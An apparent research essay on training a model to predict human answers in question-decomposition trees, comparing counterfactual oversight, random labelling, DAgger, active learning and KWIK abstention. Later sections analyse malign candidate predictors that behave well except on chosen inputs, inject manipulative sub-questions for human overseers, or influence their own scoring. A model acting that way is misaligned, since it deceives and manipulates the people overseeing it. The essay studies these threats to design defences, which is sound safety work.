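Binz and colleagues found that each generation of Qwen base models, which have only learned to predict text, predicted people better than the last. The assistant versions did worse than the base models, and the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small, but they matter for choosing a starting point for Ĥ because the newest Qwen generations have no base versions in the larger sizes. Centaur's results suggest that further training on human answers can make up for at least some of the gap.

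### From researchers' questions to generated ones

Machine-generated sub-questions could be harder or easier to predict than the questions in these studies. The moral scenarios and economic games were hard to predict partly because people disagree about them. Some sub-questions would be much easier because nearly everyone gives the same answer. For example, a model that can calculate 5 × 6 can also predict what a person will answer, and breaking a question down well should produce many sub-questions like this.

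Answers to other sub-questions would be harder to predict. Survey questions and experiments make sense by themselves and have a fixed list of answers, whereas a node in a tree may lack context, and its answer may be a paragraph or another sub-question. None of these studies measured how well a model predicts which sub-question a person would ask next, although a decomposition tree depends on such predictions at every node above the leaves. The book-summary project had people respond to machine-written inputs, but it measured the quality of the summaries rather than how well a model predicted people's responses.

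The scores are also averages, which can hide failures on a kind of question that is rare in the test set but common in a tree. A direct test would ask the same people twice about questions taken from each depth of a running tree, showing them the sub-answers that Ĥ supplied. Comparing Ĥ's accuracy with the people's consistency at each depth would show whether answers to deeper questions are harder for Ĥ to predict or people just answer those questions less consistently.

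## Is it enough to put a random sample of sub-questions to people?

People can answer some of the sub-questions that Ĥ receives in a running tree, and Ĥ can train on their answers, so that its training questions come from the same tree as its test questions. The simplest way to choose these sub-questions is at random. Christiano worked out a version of this, which he calls counterfactual oversight.

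### Answering first and tossing the coin afterwards

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that consults a person with a small probability, say 0.001 percent, each time it needs a human judgement. Either way, the system acts on its own prediction of what the person would say. The person's answer can arrive long after the decision, so one person can oversee many decisions and spend hours on a question that the system settled in seconds.

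In a decomposition tree, Ĥ would answer every question, and the tree would return its result without waiting for human answers. A person would then answer each randomly selected question, given the same input Ĥ had, including any sub-answers from Ĥ. If each question in the 2,047-node tree had a 0.001 percent chance of selection, a person would answer about one question every 49 runs.

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why this closes the gap between training and use. The coin flip doesn't depend on the question, so every tree question has the same chance of becoming a training question. In the notation of the ratio bound, C(x) equals T(x) for every question, W is 1, and Ĥ's expected error on the sampled questions equals its error on the tree. Nobody has to list the possible questions or estimate how common they are.

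This only works if Ĥ can't predict the coin. If people answered questions only on weekdays, a predictor could be accurate on weekdays and wrong at weekends, and training would never correct it. Christiano doubts that researchers would ever need a cryptographic random number generator for this. He considers the full scheme overkill in most cases, but finds it reassuring that extreme cases have a very robust solution that requires fairly few resources.

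The person must also answer without any influence from Ĥ's answer, as Dai (2019) points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Otherwise Ĥ can score well by making self-fulfilling predictions. For instance, a worker who has already read the tree's final count of primes might repeat it. Locking the prediction away until scoring may not rule this out, because the score still comes from a physical system, which the predictor might be able to influence. Dai first thought it would, but changed his mind after Alex Turner raised this objection in the comments.

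### Wrong answers before the first correction

Random labelling matches the two sets of questions on average, but it can take a long time to find a particular mistake. Suppose Ĥ always gets one kind of question wrong. If each wrong answer has a 0.001 percent chance of going to a person, Ĥ gives an average of 100,000 wrong answers before anyone sees one. This number doesn't depend on how common the kind is, but rarer kinds take longer to reach it. At 100,000 questions a day, the average wait is two days if the kind makes up half of all questions, and a million days if it makes up one in a million.

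Retraining Ĥ changes the sub-questions and sub-answers it produces, so new kinds of question can also keep appearing. Christiano and colleagues had to keep updating H′ for a similar reason in their 2018 experiments. A random sample reflects these changes because it comes from the current tree, but Ĥ adapts only after people have answered enough of the new questions.

According to *low stakes alignment*, a system may behave poorly for a while after its inputs change, but the total harm done while it adapts is small if each decision matters little. Dai warns that a predictor built with current techniques might do very badly during that time, possibly in a malign way. In a tree, a sub-question is low stakes only if the nodes above it keep most errors in its answer from reaching the final answer.

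### A million bad days

In the essay on active learning, Arbital gives a way to calculate the cost of random labelling. A system answers N = 100,000 questions a day, always from the same distribution, and a person answers one of them. A day is bad if any of the 100,000 predictions is unacceptable. The calculation makes two assumptions about Ĥ's excess log loss over the essay's good-enough reference predictor:

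- If the expected excess on a day's questions is less than 1 bit, all of that day's predictions are acceptable.
- Over any sequence of answered questions, the total excess is at most R = 10 bits.

An R of 10 describes a predictor that starts with a lot of relevant information. For example, if a Bayesian predictor initially gives the reference a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the right model, its total log loss will be at most 10 bits higher than the reference's, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

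Christiano says that choosing the question at random leads to N × R, or 1,000,000, bad days. He doesn't derive the figure, but it follows in four steps:

1. On a bad day, Ĥ's expected excess over all 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit, since otherwise every prediction would have been acceptable.
2. The person answers one of these questions at random, so the expected excess on that question is at least 1/100,000 of a bit.
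3. After B bad days, the expected total excess on the answered questions is at least B/100,000 bits.
4. This total can't exceed 10 bits, so B is at most 1,000,000 on average.

A million days is more than 2,700 years. The derivation also assumes that Ĥ never does better than the reference on good days. If it did, the bits it saved would allow more bad days.

The bound can't be improved much without further assumptions. Suppose Ĥ matches the reference on every question except one odd kind, which comes up once a day and on which Ĥ loses a full bit. The person gets an odd question once every 100,000 days on average. If Ĥ learns nothing useful until it has ten of these answers, it will keep losing a bit a day for about a million days.

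Having people answer more questions each day shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total number of answers they must give. At 1,000 answers a day, there are only about 1,000 bad days, but people still give about a million answers. A better predictor helps only in proportion to how much it lowers R. Even if R is 1 bit, there can be 100,000 bad days at one answer a day.

For a tree of 2,047 nodes, the bound is only 20,470 bad runs if each run counts as a day and a person answers one question per run. But for the prime-counting tree, N is about 2.5 × 10³⁰, because every node counts whether or not the system queries it. A sample of real queries can't reveal a bad answer at a node the system never reaches, even if Ĥ predicts the mistake and the mistake affects the root.

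Christiano would like a bound that doesn't grow with N, which would require choosing questions more cleverly than at random.

### The same idea in imitation learning

DAgger, the algorithm from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell that collects an expert's choices in situations the learner has reached, also takes its training questions from the system in use. Its name is short for Dataset Aggregation. Ross and colleagues describe the procedure as follows, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation:

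1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the record.
2. That policy performs the task and gets into situations of its own making. The expert may take over some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.
3. The expert labels every situation that came up with the action they would have taken.
4. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
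5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the designer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

Ĥ would run the decomposition tree, people would answer every question that came up, and Ĥ would retrain on all the answers so far.

The experiments show why the source of the questions matters. In a racing game, a human expert labelled about 1,000 images per lap with the right steering. A policy trained only on the expert's own laps kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it trained on, because the laps were all similar and contained few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy trained on its play often got stuck directly in front of obstacles, a position missing from its training data, and more of the same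 data didn't help. DAgger's policies also got stuck there in early rounds, but the expert then labelled that position, and the policies learned to get out.

DAgger helped less when the learner's mistakes changed little of its input. In a handwriting test, a program read words one letter at a time and used its guess at each letter to help with the next. DAgger raised its accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. By analogy, DAgger might help Ĥ less at the leaves, whose inputs contain no sub-answers, than at the nodes that combine several.

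### What DAgger guarantees

Let T be the number of steps in a task, and let ε be the lowest average error that any single available policy could achieve over the situations from all the rounds. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly T rounds, at least one policy in the sequence has an error rate, in the situations it creates itself, of at most ε plus a term of order 1/T. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a learning method whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight.

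The guarantee therefore depends on ε being small. If no single model can match the person on both ordinary and strange questions, more rounds won't fix that. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, similarly notes that DAgger's bounds depend on such assumptions and don't guarantee good performance with finite data.

With finite data, the proof requires on the order of T² runs. If each run makes T = 2,047 calls to Ĥ, that is about 4.2 million runs, and answering every question in them would take 8.6 billion human answers, ignoring constant factors. Ross and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis might require only about T runs, or some 4.2 million answers. An error of order 1/T still allows about one wrong answer per run.

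Random labelling can do better than DAgger here. The sampling part of the proof only requires each run to give an unbiased estimate of the error rate that lies between 0 and 1. Labelling one randomly chosen question per run gives such an estimate, though a less precise one, so the same argument works with 4.2 million answers instead of 8.6 billion.

Labels also take longer to collect for a tree of sub-questions than for a racing game. The 15 rounds in the kart experiment used about 15,000 labels, each a joystick position. At 15 minutes each, the limit that Ought sets for its workers, 15,000 answers would take 3,750 hours. Later versions of DAgger save effort by asking for labels on only some of the situations, as *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains.

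People may also give worse labels in situations that a machine has created. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes it hard for experts to correct a robot. Such switching is less of a problem in a tree of sub-questions, where a worker can answer a question on its own, hours later, but the strangeness of the questions may affect the labels more.

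Language-model developers have seen a similar problem with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and a teacher model shows how it would have continued at each point. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained this way. But the student's text can contain flawed reasoning and phrasing that were absent from the teacher's training. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) reports that this makes the teacher's guidance worse, especially when the student has written a lot.

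Ĥ should still predict a person's answer when the question puzzles them. But if puzzled people answer less consistently, random labelling will need more labels for the questions whose answers are hardest to predict.

### How many answers does it take to check?

Random answers can also show how often Ĥ is wrong. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n random answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below p, we need this chance to be at most 5 percent:

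(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A sample of 300 answers with no errors therefore shows that the error rate is below about 1 percent, and a sample of 3,000 with no errors shows that it is below 0.1 percent. By the same rule, confirming that the 2,047-node tree meets its limit of 0.0024 percent per node requires 123,000 answers with no errors. At 15 minutes each, those answers would take more than 30,000 hours.

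Ĥ's error rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A predictor with half the permitted error rate gets through 123,000 answers without a mistake only 22 percent of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate does so 74 percent of the time. Allowing one mistake raises the required sample to about 194,000 answers.

People's inconsistency makes a perfect score even less likely. If someone gives their usual answer 99.9 percent of the time, an Ĥ that always predicts the usual answer will still mismatch the person's answer about 123 times in 123,000. The test can therefore count only clearly unacceptable answers as errors, and somebody has to judge which ones those are.

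The result also applies only to the version of Ĥ that people tested. Under counterfactual oversight, Ĥ answers before it trains on the person's reply, so every reply is a fair test of the version that answered. But if Ĥ changes every day, 123,000 replies measure the average error of many versions on many slightly different trees. Certifying one version requires freezing it for the whole test.

Any test of this kind can detect only errors that occur in the sample. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a way to estimate from a network's weights how often rare failures will occur, including failures that have never appeared in a sample.

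### Which nodes should the sample come from?

A uniform sample takes most of its questions from the bottom of the tree. In the 2,047-node binary tree, each draw has a 1 in 2,047 chance of picking the root, so 1,000 draws have a 61 percent chance of missing it, even though the root's answer is the one the user sees.

The alternative is to pick a depth at random and then a question at that depth. Wu and colleagues did this when they collected data from whole books. The final summary was less than half a percent of the tasks in a typical book but a quarter of the sample, because there were four depths to choose from. They describe their choice of nodes as ad hoc and didn't compare it with uniform sampling, so the project doesn't show whether it helped.

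In the binary tree, sampling by depth gives each of the 11 levels 9.1 percent of the sample. Each leaf is then 5.5 times less likely to be drawn than in a uniform sample, so W is 5.5 instead of 1. This increase is modest, and the weights that correct for the uneven sampling are known exactly because the designer chose the probabilities. But guaranteeing an error rate of at most 0.0024 percent over the whole tree would take about 675,000 answers instead of 123,000, because all the errors might be at the leaves.

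Sampling by depth is far more likely than uniform sampling to find the error at 100100. A uniform draw from all the prefixes in the prime-counting tree has about a 1 in 2.5 × 10³⁰ chance of picking that node. If the designer first picks a random length from 1 to 100 and then a random prefix of that length, the chance is 1 in 6,400. The designer can do this without running the whole tree by starting at the root and following a random sub-question at each step. This also reaches questions that the system would not have asked in normal use. But the chance of picking a single bad prefix of 60 bits is still only about 1 in 10²⁰.

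We can also sample nodes in proportion to how much they affect the root. In the earlier toy model of a binary tree, a wrong sub-answer makes the answer above it wrong with probability s, so an error at depth d reaches the root with probability about sᵈ. There are 2ᵈ nodes at that depth, so the level's share of the sample should be proportional to (2s)ᵈ. If the sample contains no errors, the number of answers needed to show that the root is wrong at most 5 percent of the time is about 60 times the sum of (2s)ᵈ over all levels.

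| s | Share of sample at the root | Share at the leaves | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22% | 2.3% | 270 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 660 |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 19% | 1,900 |
| 1 | 0.05% | 50% | 123,000 |

Sampling by depth is right when s is 0.5, and uniform sampling is right when every error reaches the root. If higher nodes stop many errors from reaching the root, checking the tree takes hundreds of times less work.

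The saving depends on knowing s. Suppose the designer assumes s is 0.4 when it is actually 0.6, and collects 270 answers, about six of them at the leaves. A predictor that is wrong on 30 percent of the leaves and perfect everywhere else would pass this test about one time in seven, and its root answer would be wrong half the time. Distribution shift makes this mistake more likely, because s may be higher for strange errors than for the ordinary errors a designer would use to measure it.

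## Can the system choose which sub-questions people should answer?

People who answer a random sample of sub-questions spend most of their time confirming what Ĥ already gets right. In Christiano's example, with 100,000 questions and one human answer a day, random sampling allows up to a million bad days. Active querying tries to direct the same human effort to questions that Ĥ is likely to get wrong, but these are hard to find without knowing the answers.

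### Discarding the candidates that lose

The standard method keeps many candidate predictors. The system looks for the question on which their predictions differ most, asks a person to answer it, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong answer.

Suppose Hugh is estimating the cost of bus routes, and nobody knows whether he counts tolls as road costs, whether he rounds up, or whether he includes drivers' waiting time. Eight candidate predictors cover every combination of these habits and otherwise agree. His answer about tolls eliminates four of them, his answer about rounding eliminates two more, and his answer about waiting time leaves one. If each of these questions comes up once a day among 100,000 others, and Hugh answers one question a day, a system that chooses these questions needs three days. Choosing questions at random would take about 183,000 days on average to hit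 all three.

Eight candidates can also be much harder to separate. Suppose each one predicts that Hugh has a single quirk, each on a different question, and they agree on everything else. Each of those eight questions splits the candidates seven to one, so an answer usually eliminates only one candidate. Finding Hugh's real quirk can take seven answers, and until then most of the candidates are wrong about it.

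Christiano's essay on Arbital gives a bound for predictors that consist of explicit, weighted candidates. If at least a thousandth of them are good, asking the most disputed question each day leads to at most 1,000 bad days. He credits this to standard techniques without giving the proof, but a simple version assumes yes-or-no questions, a person who never wavers, and good candidates that always match the person:

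1. The system answers with the weighted majority of the remaining candidates.
2. On a bad day, the majority is wrong about some question, so the good candidates are in the minority on it. They hold at least a thousandth of the original weight.
3. The minority on the most disputed question is at least that large.
4. Whichever side turns out to be wrong, the system discards at least a thousandth of the original weight. This can happen at most 1,000 times.

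If the disputed questions always split the candidates evenly, as Hugh's habits did, about ten answers are enough.

Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than min(2ᴿ, N) bad days, where N is the number of questions a day and R is the most bits the predictor can lose to a good reference. With R = 10, 2ᴿ is about 1,000. The hard case is the quirks example with 1,024 equally likely candidates instead of eight. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) describes the same obstacle for yes-or-no questions. If n candidates each have the answer "yes" to a different question and "no" to all others, any learner needs a number of queries proportional to n in the worst case.

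The floor rises quickly with R. At 17 bits, 2ᴿ is above 100,000, so N becomes the smaller number. Random labelling guarantees at most N × R bad days, so from 17 bits on, choosing questions can improve the worst-case guarantee by at most a factor of R.

### When nobody can list the candidates

A neural network gives one distribution over answers, and nobody can read off which candidate models of Hugh went into it. Christiano calls such a predictor opaque.

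He considers having the predictor find its own weak spots by generating questions it predicts it will answer badly. If it does answer one badly, it learns a lot from the person's reply. If it answers well but would have answered some other question badly, it at least learns that it searched in the wrong place. This second kind of progress may be exponentially slower, which is where the 2ᴿ comes from.

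Deciding what counts as a bad answer from Ĥ is difficult because a large loss can be unavoidable. Suppose the system asks Hugh to pick a three-digit number, and he picks one at random. Even the best predictor loses about 9.8 bits on his answer. If the system asks where he puts tolls and Ĥ can only guess between two answers, Ĥ loses just one bit, but a better predictor could have avoided that loss. A system that chose questions by largest loss would keep asking for random numbers and never ask about the tolls.

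Ĥ's excess log loss is what matters, but the designer can't calculate it without the reference predictor, which they don't have. Christiano found no clear way to estimate it from Ĥ's output, and thought that none of the usual active learning measures work in the worst case.

Asking Hugh the same question twice would help a little, because he would repeat his answer about tolls but not his random number. But he would also repeat the first telephone number he ever learned, which Ĥ couldn't have predicted and which wouldn't help it predict his other answers.

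Designers can also train several networks and treat them as the candidates. This is practical, but the bound of 1,000 bad days holds only if some candidates are good on the disputed questions. Networks trained on the same answers may all make the same mistake, and then they won't disagree about it.

### A question for every string of up to 100 bits

Christiano was especially interested in choosing questions for the prime-counting tree, where every string of up to 100 bits counts towards N, whether or not its question comes up. If people could answer a billion questions a second, answering all 2.5 × 10³⁰ once would take about 80 trillion years. Even a bound that grew with the square root of N would allow more than four trillion years of bad days. A bound that grew with the logarithm of N would be fine, since log₂ N is only about 101, as would a bound that depended only on R, if R was small.

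The system also can't compare candidates at 10³⁰ nodes to find where they differ. The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor suggested a way around this in the comments on her post *a scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. The system takes two candidates that give different answers at the root and checks whether they also make different predictions about what the person at the root does. If both predict that the person would ask the same sub-questions and combine the answers in the same way, they must give different answers to one of the sub-questions. The system moves to that sub-question and repeats the check.

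In the prime counter, this search goes from the root to 100100 in six steps, and no search takes more than 100 steps. It finds only disagreements that affect the root, but the others can't change the root's answer.

Taylor's method makes the search manageable if there are two candidates to compare. It doesn't provide the candidates, so opacity remains a problem. It also doesn't avoid the worst case, in which each answer eliminates only one candidate.

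Nobody seems to have published a solution to the tree-structured problem since. Christiano acknowledged that a solution might be impossible, which he thought would be a real challenge to building a system from predicted human answers. Theory for much simpler problems is also incomplete. Wang and Dughmi study yes-or-no questions with no noise and a known class of candidates, and they can only conjecture which classes can be learned quickly when the learner can ask any question.

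### How much does choosing save?

Choosing the sub-questions can greatly reduce the number that people need to answer when the candidates have a simple structure. Suppose a person rejects any sub-answer that looks too large, and H′ has to learn the cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1. A learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining range can find the cut-off to within a thousandth in about ten questions. A learner that asks random questions needs on the order of 1,000, because few of them land close to the cut-off.

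If the person instead rejects only figures inside one narrow band, choosing questions no longer gives this kind of saving, because the band could be anywhere and an answer about a figure outside it reveals almost nothing about where it is. Wang and Dughmi show that this is true even for learners that can invent any question.

The star number measures how bad this can get. It is the size of the largest set of questions for which some candidate has, for each question, a rival that answers that question differently and the rest of the set identically. In the example with eight quirks, the star number is seven. Wang and Dughmi cite a theorem about a learner that chooses which naturally occurring questions to have answered. If the star number is finite, the number of answers the learner needs grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error. If the star number is infinite, the number of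 answers grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

For noiseless problems, *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) finds clear worst-case gains over random labelling when the star number is well below d/ε, where d is the VC dimension. This isn't promising for Ĥ, because a network flexible enough to change any one answer without changing the others has a star number as large as the number of questions.

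Inconsistent answers also limit the savings. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (2021) discusses Kääriäinen's result that under arbitrary noise, choosing questions can't improve on the 1/ε² rate of asking random ones. Here ε is the extra error above that of the best candidate, so halving it takes four times as many answers with either method.

Choosing which sub-questions people answer can still reduce the number of answers needed by a constant factor. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proved that the leading term in the number of answers is always smaller than for random labelling, by a factor proportional to the best candidate's error rate. Earlier general results guaranteed a gain only in restricted cases.

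Suppose the best candidate is wrong 10 percent of the time because Hugh wavers, and we want an error rate within one percentage point of that. Ignoring constants, the leading term in the number of answers needed is about 1,000 × d if the questions are picked at random and 100 × d if the learner chooses them. This is consistent with the example of the quirks, because when people hardly waver, the leading term almost disappears and the remaining terms determine how many answers the learner needs.

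### Experiments on choosing labels for language models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing what to label helps with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on judgements about which of two responses is better. The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. In one condition, an AI judge compared random pairs of the model's own responses. In the other, the system first picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, and then the pairs whose implied scores were furthest apart.

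Choosing what to label gave no consistent advantage over random sampling, and it made each round take about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's own fresh responses are informative enough for a random sample to work well. This is modestly encouraging for labelling random sub-questions in a tree, since those also come from the system in use.

Choosing the pairs did help in one case where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless on random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With chosen pairs, accuracy changed by less than half a point. The study tested only one way of choosing pairs, and its scores are averages over ordinary prompts, so you couldn't tell from them whether the model had corrected a rare mistake.

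Other work has had better results. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its method for choosing pairs consistently beat existing methods on real and synthetic preference data, and proves a bound on the number of labels it needs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also claims that its method needs less human annotation, but advises anyone deploying such a system to monitor it for distribution shift.

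Results from simulated people may not hold for real ones. In the main experiments of *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a program stood in for people and always preferred whichever behaviour earned more reward in a simulated control task. With preferences from real crowd workers, no method predicted the preferences well, and none did better with chosen comparisons than with random ones. The researchers suspect that the workers' preferences fell into several distinct groups, which their models couldn't represent. A tree of sub-questions answered by interchangeable workers might have the same problem.

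### Confident mistakes that nobody checks

Most practical methods choose questions on which the model has low confidence, so they miss its confident mistakes. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with photographs of birds. If most water birds in the training data appear in front of water, a classifier can learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. It will then label a duck in a field as a land bird with high confidence. The system therefore won't select that photograph for a person to label, and will instead select photographs that the classifier already gets right but with low confidence.

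Random labelling would eventually reach the duck, so choosing by uncertainty can be worse than random labelling under the kind of shift that a decomposition tree can produce.

Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues suggest choosing whole sources of data, such as cameras or regions, instead of single photographs. The system averages the classifier's uncertainty over all the photographs from each source, then asks about examples from the sources with the highest averages. The average should be higher for an unfamiliar source even if the classifier is overconfident about many of its photographs. In their experiments, this improved accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst.

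In a decomposition tree, the source could be a question's depth or the branch it came from, which the system can record without extra work. That might show that Ĥ is less confident below depth 3. It wouldn't reveal a single bad answer at 100100 among thousands of good ones, and it would fail if Ĥ were equally confident at every depth.

### Questions that people can't answer

A system that can ask any question tends to ask strange ones. Most early research on choosing questions let the learner construct its own inputs, according to Freund, Seung and colleagues. *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, by Baum and Lang, describes an algorithm of this kind that did well in tests where an artificial network supplied the answers.

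In 1992, Lang and Baum tried the method on handwritten digits, with people answering. Images near the boundary between two digits are the most informative for telling them apart, so the algorithm showed people images like a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7. People couldn't label these reliably, and the attempt failed.

Sub-questions in words could have the same problem, since the text on which two networks differ most may well be gibberish. Hugh's reaction to gibberish is still the correct target for Ĥ, but asking him for it wastes his time if such text never comes up in the tree.

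People also hesitate over questions that make sense. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Vartanian and colleagues) gives the example of someone who is sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball and comes across a page selling basketball jerseys. Earlier studies found that people may put off such cases until they have seen several, then suddenly decide how to treat them all.

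Huang and colleagues model this by giving the person a probability β of making up their mind each time a new example of the difficult kind appears. Their algorithm discards no candidates when the person says "I don't know". In the worst case, waiting for a decision adds on the order of 1/β questions for each difficult kind, or about 20 if β is 5 percent.

The sudden decision creates an extra problem for HCH. Each copy of Hugh in the tree starts without having seen the other jerseys, so a faithful Ĥ should predict that he hesitates. Someone who has just labelled 20 similar pages is no longer in Hugh's position. Active querying is more likely than random labelling to put people in that situation, because it keeps selecting similar questions.

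### Candidates that disagree on purpose

Strange questions could also be dangerous. Christiano's companion post, *active learning for opaque predictors*, describes a predictor that gives a 50 percent probability to an adversarial hypothesis, which says that its observations come from a simulation controlled by someone with their own goals. This hypothesis differs from the ordinary one only in a few carefully chosen situations. Christiano admits that this is exotic, but he wanted worst-case guarantees. A single human answer in one of those situations would rule the hypothesis out, so he wanted the system to find such situations quickly.

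Taylor pointed out that this gives a bad candidate control over what people see. If the system always asks about the biggest dispute, a bad candidate can disagree about a question that is harmful to read, such as one written to manipulate whoever answers it. The candidate loses the dispute only after someone has read the question.

Taylor's remedy is to have the system ask people only questions that come up anyway. For each one, it compares the predictions of the candidates that have done well so far. If these agree, it gives their shared answer. If they differ significantly, it asks a person, uses the person's answer and scores each candidate against it. This is close to KWIK learning. A bad candidate can predict well until a particular question arrives, but it can't make the system ask that question, and Taylor expects few naturally occurring questions to be harmful.

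A dispute might still arise when there's no time to ask anyone. Taylor's partial solution is to predict which questions are coming and settle disputes about them in advance. She adds that the search for these questions must be weak. It shouldn't look inside the candidates or check a huge number of possibilities, because a powerful search could find a question that a bad candidate had designed. Picking one of 1,000 predicted questions conveys at most ten bits, about enough to specify two letters of the alphabet.

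Using only natural questions can require many more human answers. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, analyzes this for rules that separate "yes" from "no" with a flat boundary. Natural questions can replace invented ones with nearly as few human answers, roughly if they can occur in every direction from the centre and don't concentrate on any flat surface. If some directions never occur (the coverage problem again), the number of answers needed can jump from the order of log(1/ε) to the order of 1/ε, even with unlimited natural questions to choose from.

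Even with coverage, the system may have to look through a very large number of questions to find a useful one. In Sharma's method, that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The search takes computing time rather than human time, but Taylor's rule against powerful searches limits how many questions the system may look through in advance.

### When the tree writes the questions

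Taylor's protection relies on questions that come from outside the system. In a decomposition tree, only the root question comes from outside, and Ĥ writes all the others. A bad candidate could therefore write a harmful sub-question at one node and dispute the answer at the next. The system would then ask a person that question because it had "arisen naturally".

This attack works if the system checks only final answers for disputes. It should fail if the system applies Taylor's rule to everything Ĥ writes, including sub-questions. When the bad candidate proposes a harmful sub-question, a good candidate predicts a different one. The system detects the dispute at the parent node, where the question is still ordinary, and asks a person what to do. The person writes a normal sub-question, and the bad candidate loses credit. Every question in the tree is then one that a person wrote or that a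 good candidate predicted a person would write.

One weak point in this argument is that the rule has to ignore small differences, because no two candidates give exactly the same probabilities. Suppose it ignores differences of up to 1 percent, and a bad candidate gives a harmful sub-question a 1 percent probability at every node that splits. A binary tree of depth 10 has 1,023 such nodes, so a single run could contain about ten harmful sub-questions. Keeping the chance of even one below 5 percent would mean ignoring only differences smaller than about 0.005 percent, and the system would then probably consult people constantly.

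The other weak point is searching the tree in advance. Taylor's method for finding a dispute follows the disagreement down from the root, so in the prime counter a bad candidate could steer the search through up to 100 left-or-right choices, which gives it far more influence than picking from 1,000 predicted questions. This influence is harmless when every question is about prefixes, but it may not be in a tree of open-ended questions, where each node can lead almost anywhere.

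Christiano raised a related objection in the comments on Taylor's post. A tree depends implicitly on answers to a huge number of questions, so he wasn't sure that choosing among the ones that arise would avoid the problem. Taylor replied that a question too dangerous to show a real person is probably also dangerous inside the tree. This seems right, since an accurate Ĥ would predict how a manipulated person responds and pass that response up the tree. Taylor suggested a possible exception for trees where a computer program processes the answer and no person reads it.

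Christiano agreed and withdrew the objection, but he still wanted to create problematic questions before a mistake on one could be catastrophic. He thought it might be possible to force invented questions to look like real ones, and called the situation "tricky and pretty subtle". Without invented questions, Taylor's rule finds many disputes only while the tree is running, and the tree then has to stop and wait for a person to answer.

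## Can the predictor hand over the sub-questions it cannot answer reliably?

Taylor proposed that a system ask a person when its good candidates disagree. A system that passes on a question to a person instead of answering it is said to abstain. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out a theory of abstention called KWIK learning. A KWIK learner must be accurate every time it answers, apart from a small chance that the whole run fails, and there must be a limit on how often it abstains.

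These requirements hold for any sequence of questions, even one chosen by an adversary, so the theory doesn't require coverage. Li and colleagues designed it for learners whose own behaviour affects the inputs they get later, as Ĥ's does when it runs a tree.

### Eliminating candidates without guessing

Taylor's rule already gives a KWIK learner when the list of candidates is finite and the person always answers the same question the same way. The system requests an answer only when the remaining candidates disagree, and each answer removes at least one of them, so a list of K candidates leads to at most K − 1 requests.

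Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight on every visit unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner must predict from the guest list whether a fight will happen. Ten regulars can form 1,024 groups, but there are only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the learner asks for the answer at most 89 times.

Real people do waver, so one reply can't rule a candidate out. For two candidates and yes-or-no questions, the procedure becomes:

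1. Each candidate gives a probability that the person will say "yes".
2. If the two probabilities are within ε of each other, the system answers with their average.
3. If they are further apart, the system abstains and asks the person.
4. The system counts the reply as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", squares its difference from each candidate's probability, and adds the result to that candidate's running total.
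5. After enough requests, the system drops the candidate with the higher total.

If one of the two candidates is right, the average in step 2 is off by at most ε/2. Step 5 needs about (8/ε²) × ln(3/δ) requests, where δ is the chance of failure. If δ is 5 percent, it needs about 3,300 requests for an ε of 0.1 and 330,000 for an ε of 0.01, because distinguishing someone who says "yes" half the time from someone who says it 51 percent of the time takes many replies. With K candidates, the system compares them in pairs, and the number of requests grows roughly in proportion to K.

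### The price for a tree

Taylor wanted to use this to build Ĥ. Each of her candidates is a complete set of beliefs about the person, updated as replies come in. The good candidate's probabilities must be right given the information it has, but it doesn't have to know what the person will say. Whenever the system answers, its probabilities are within ε of the good candidate's. The system needs about K/ε² human answers, up to logarithmic factors. Taylor would keep looking for questions that make the system abstain until none are left, then freeze the system.

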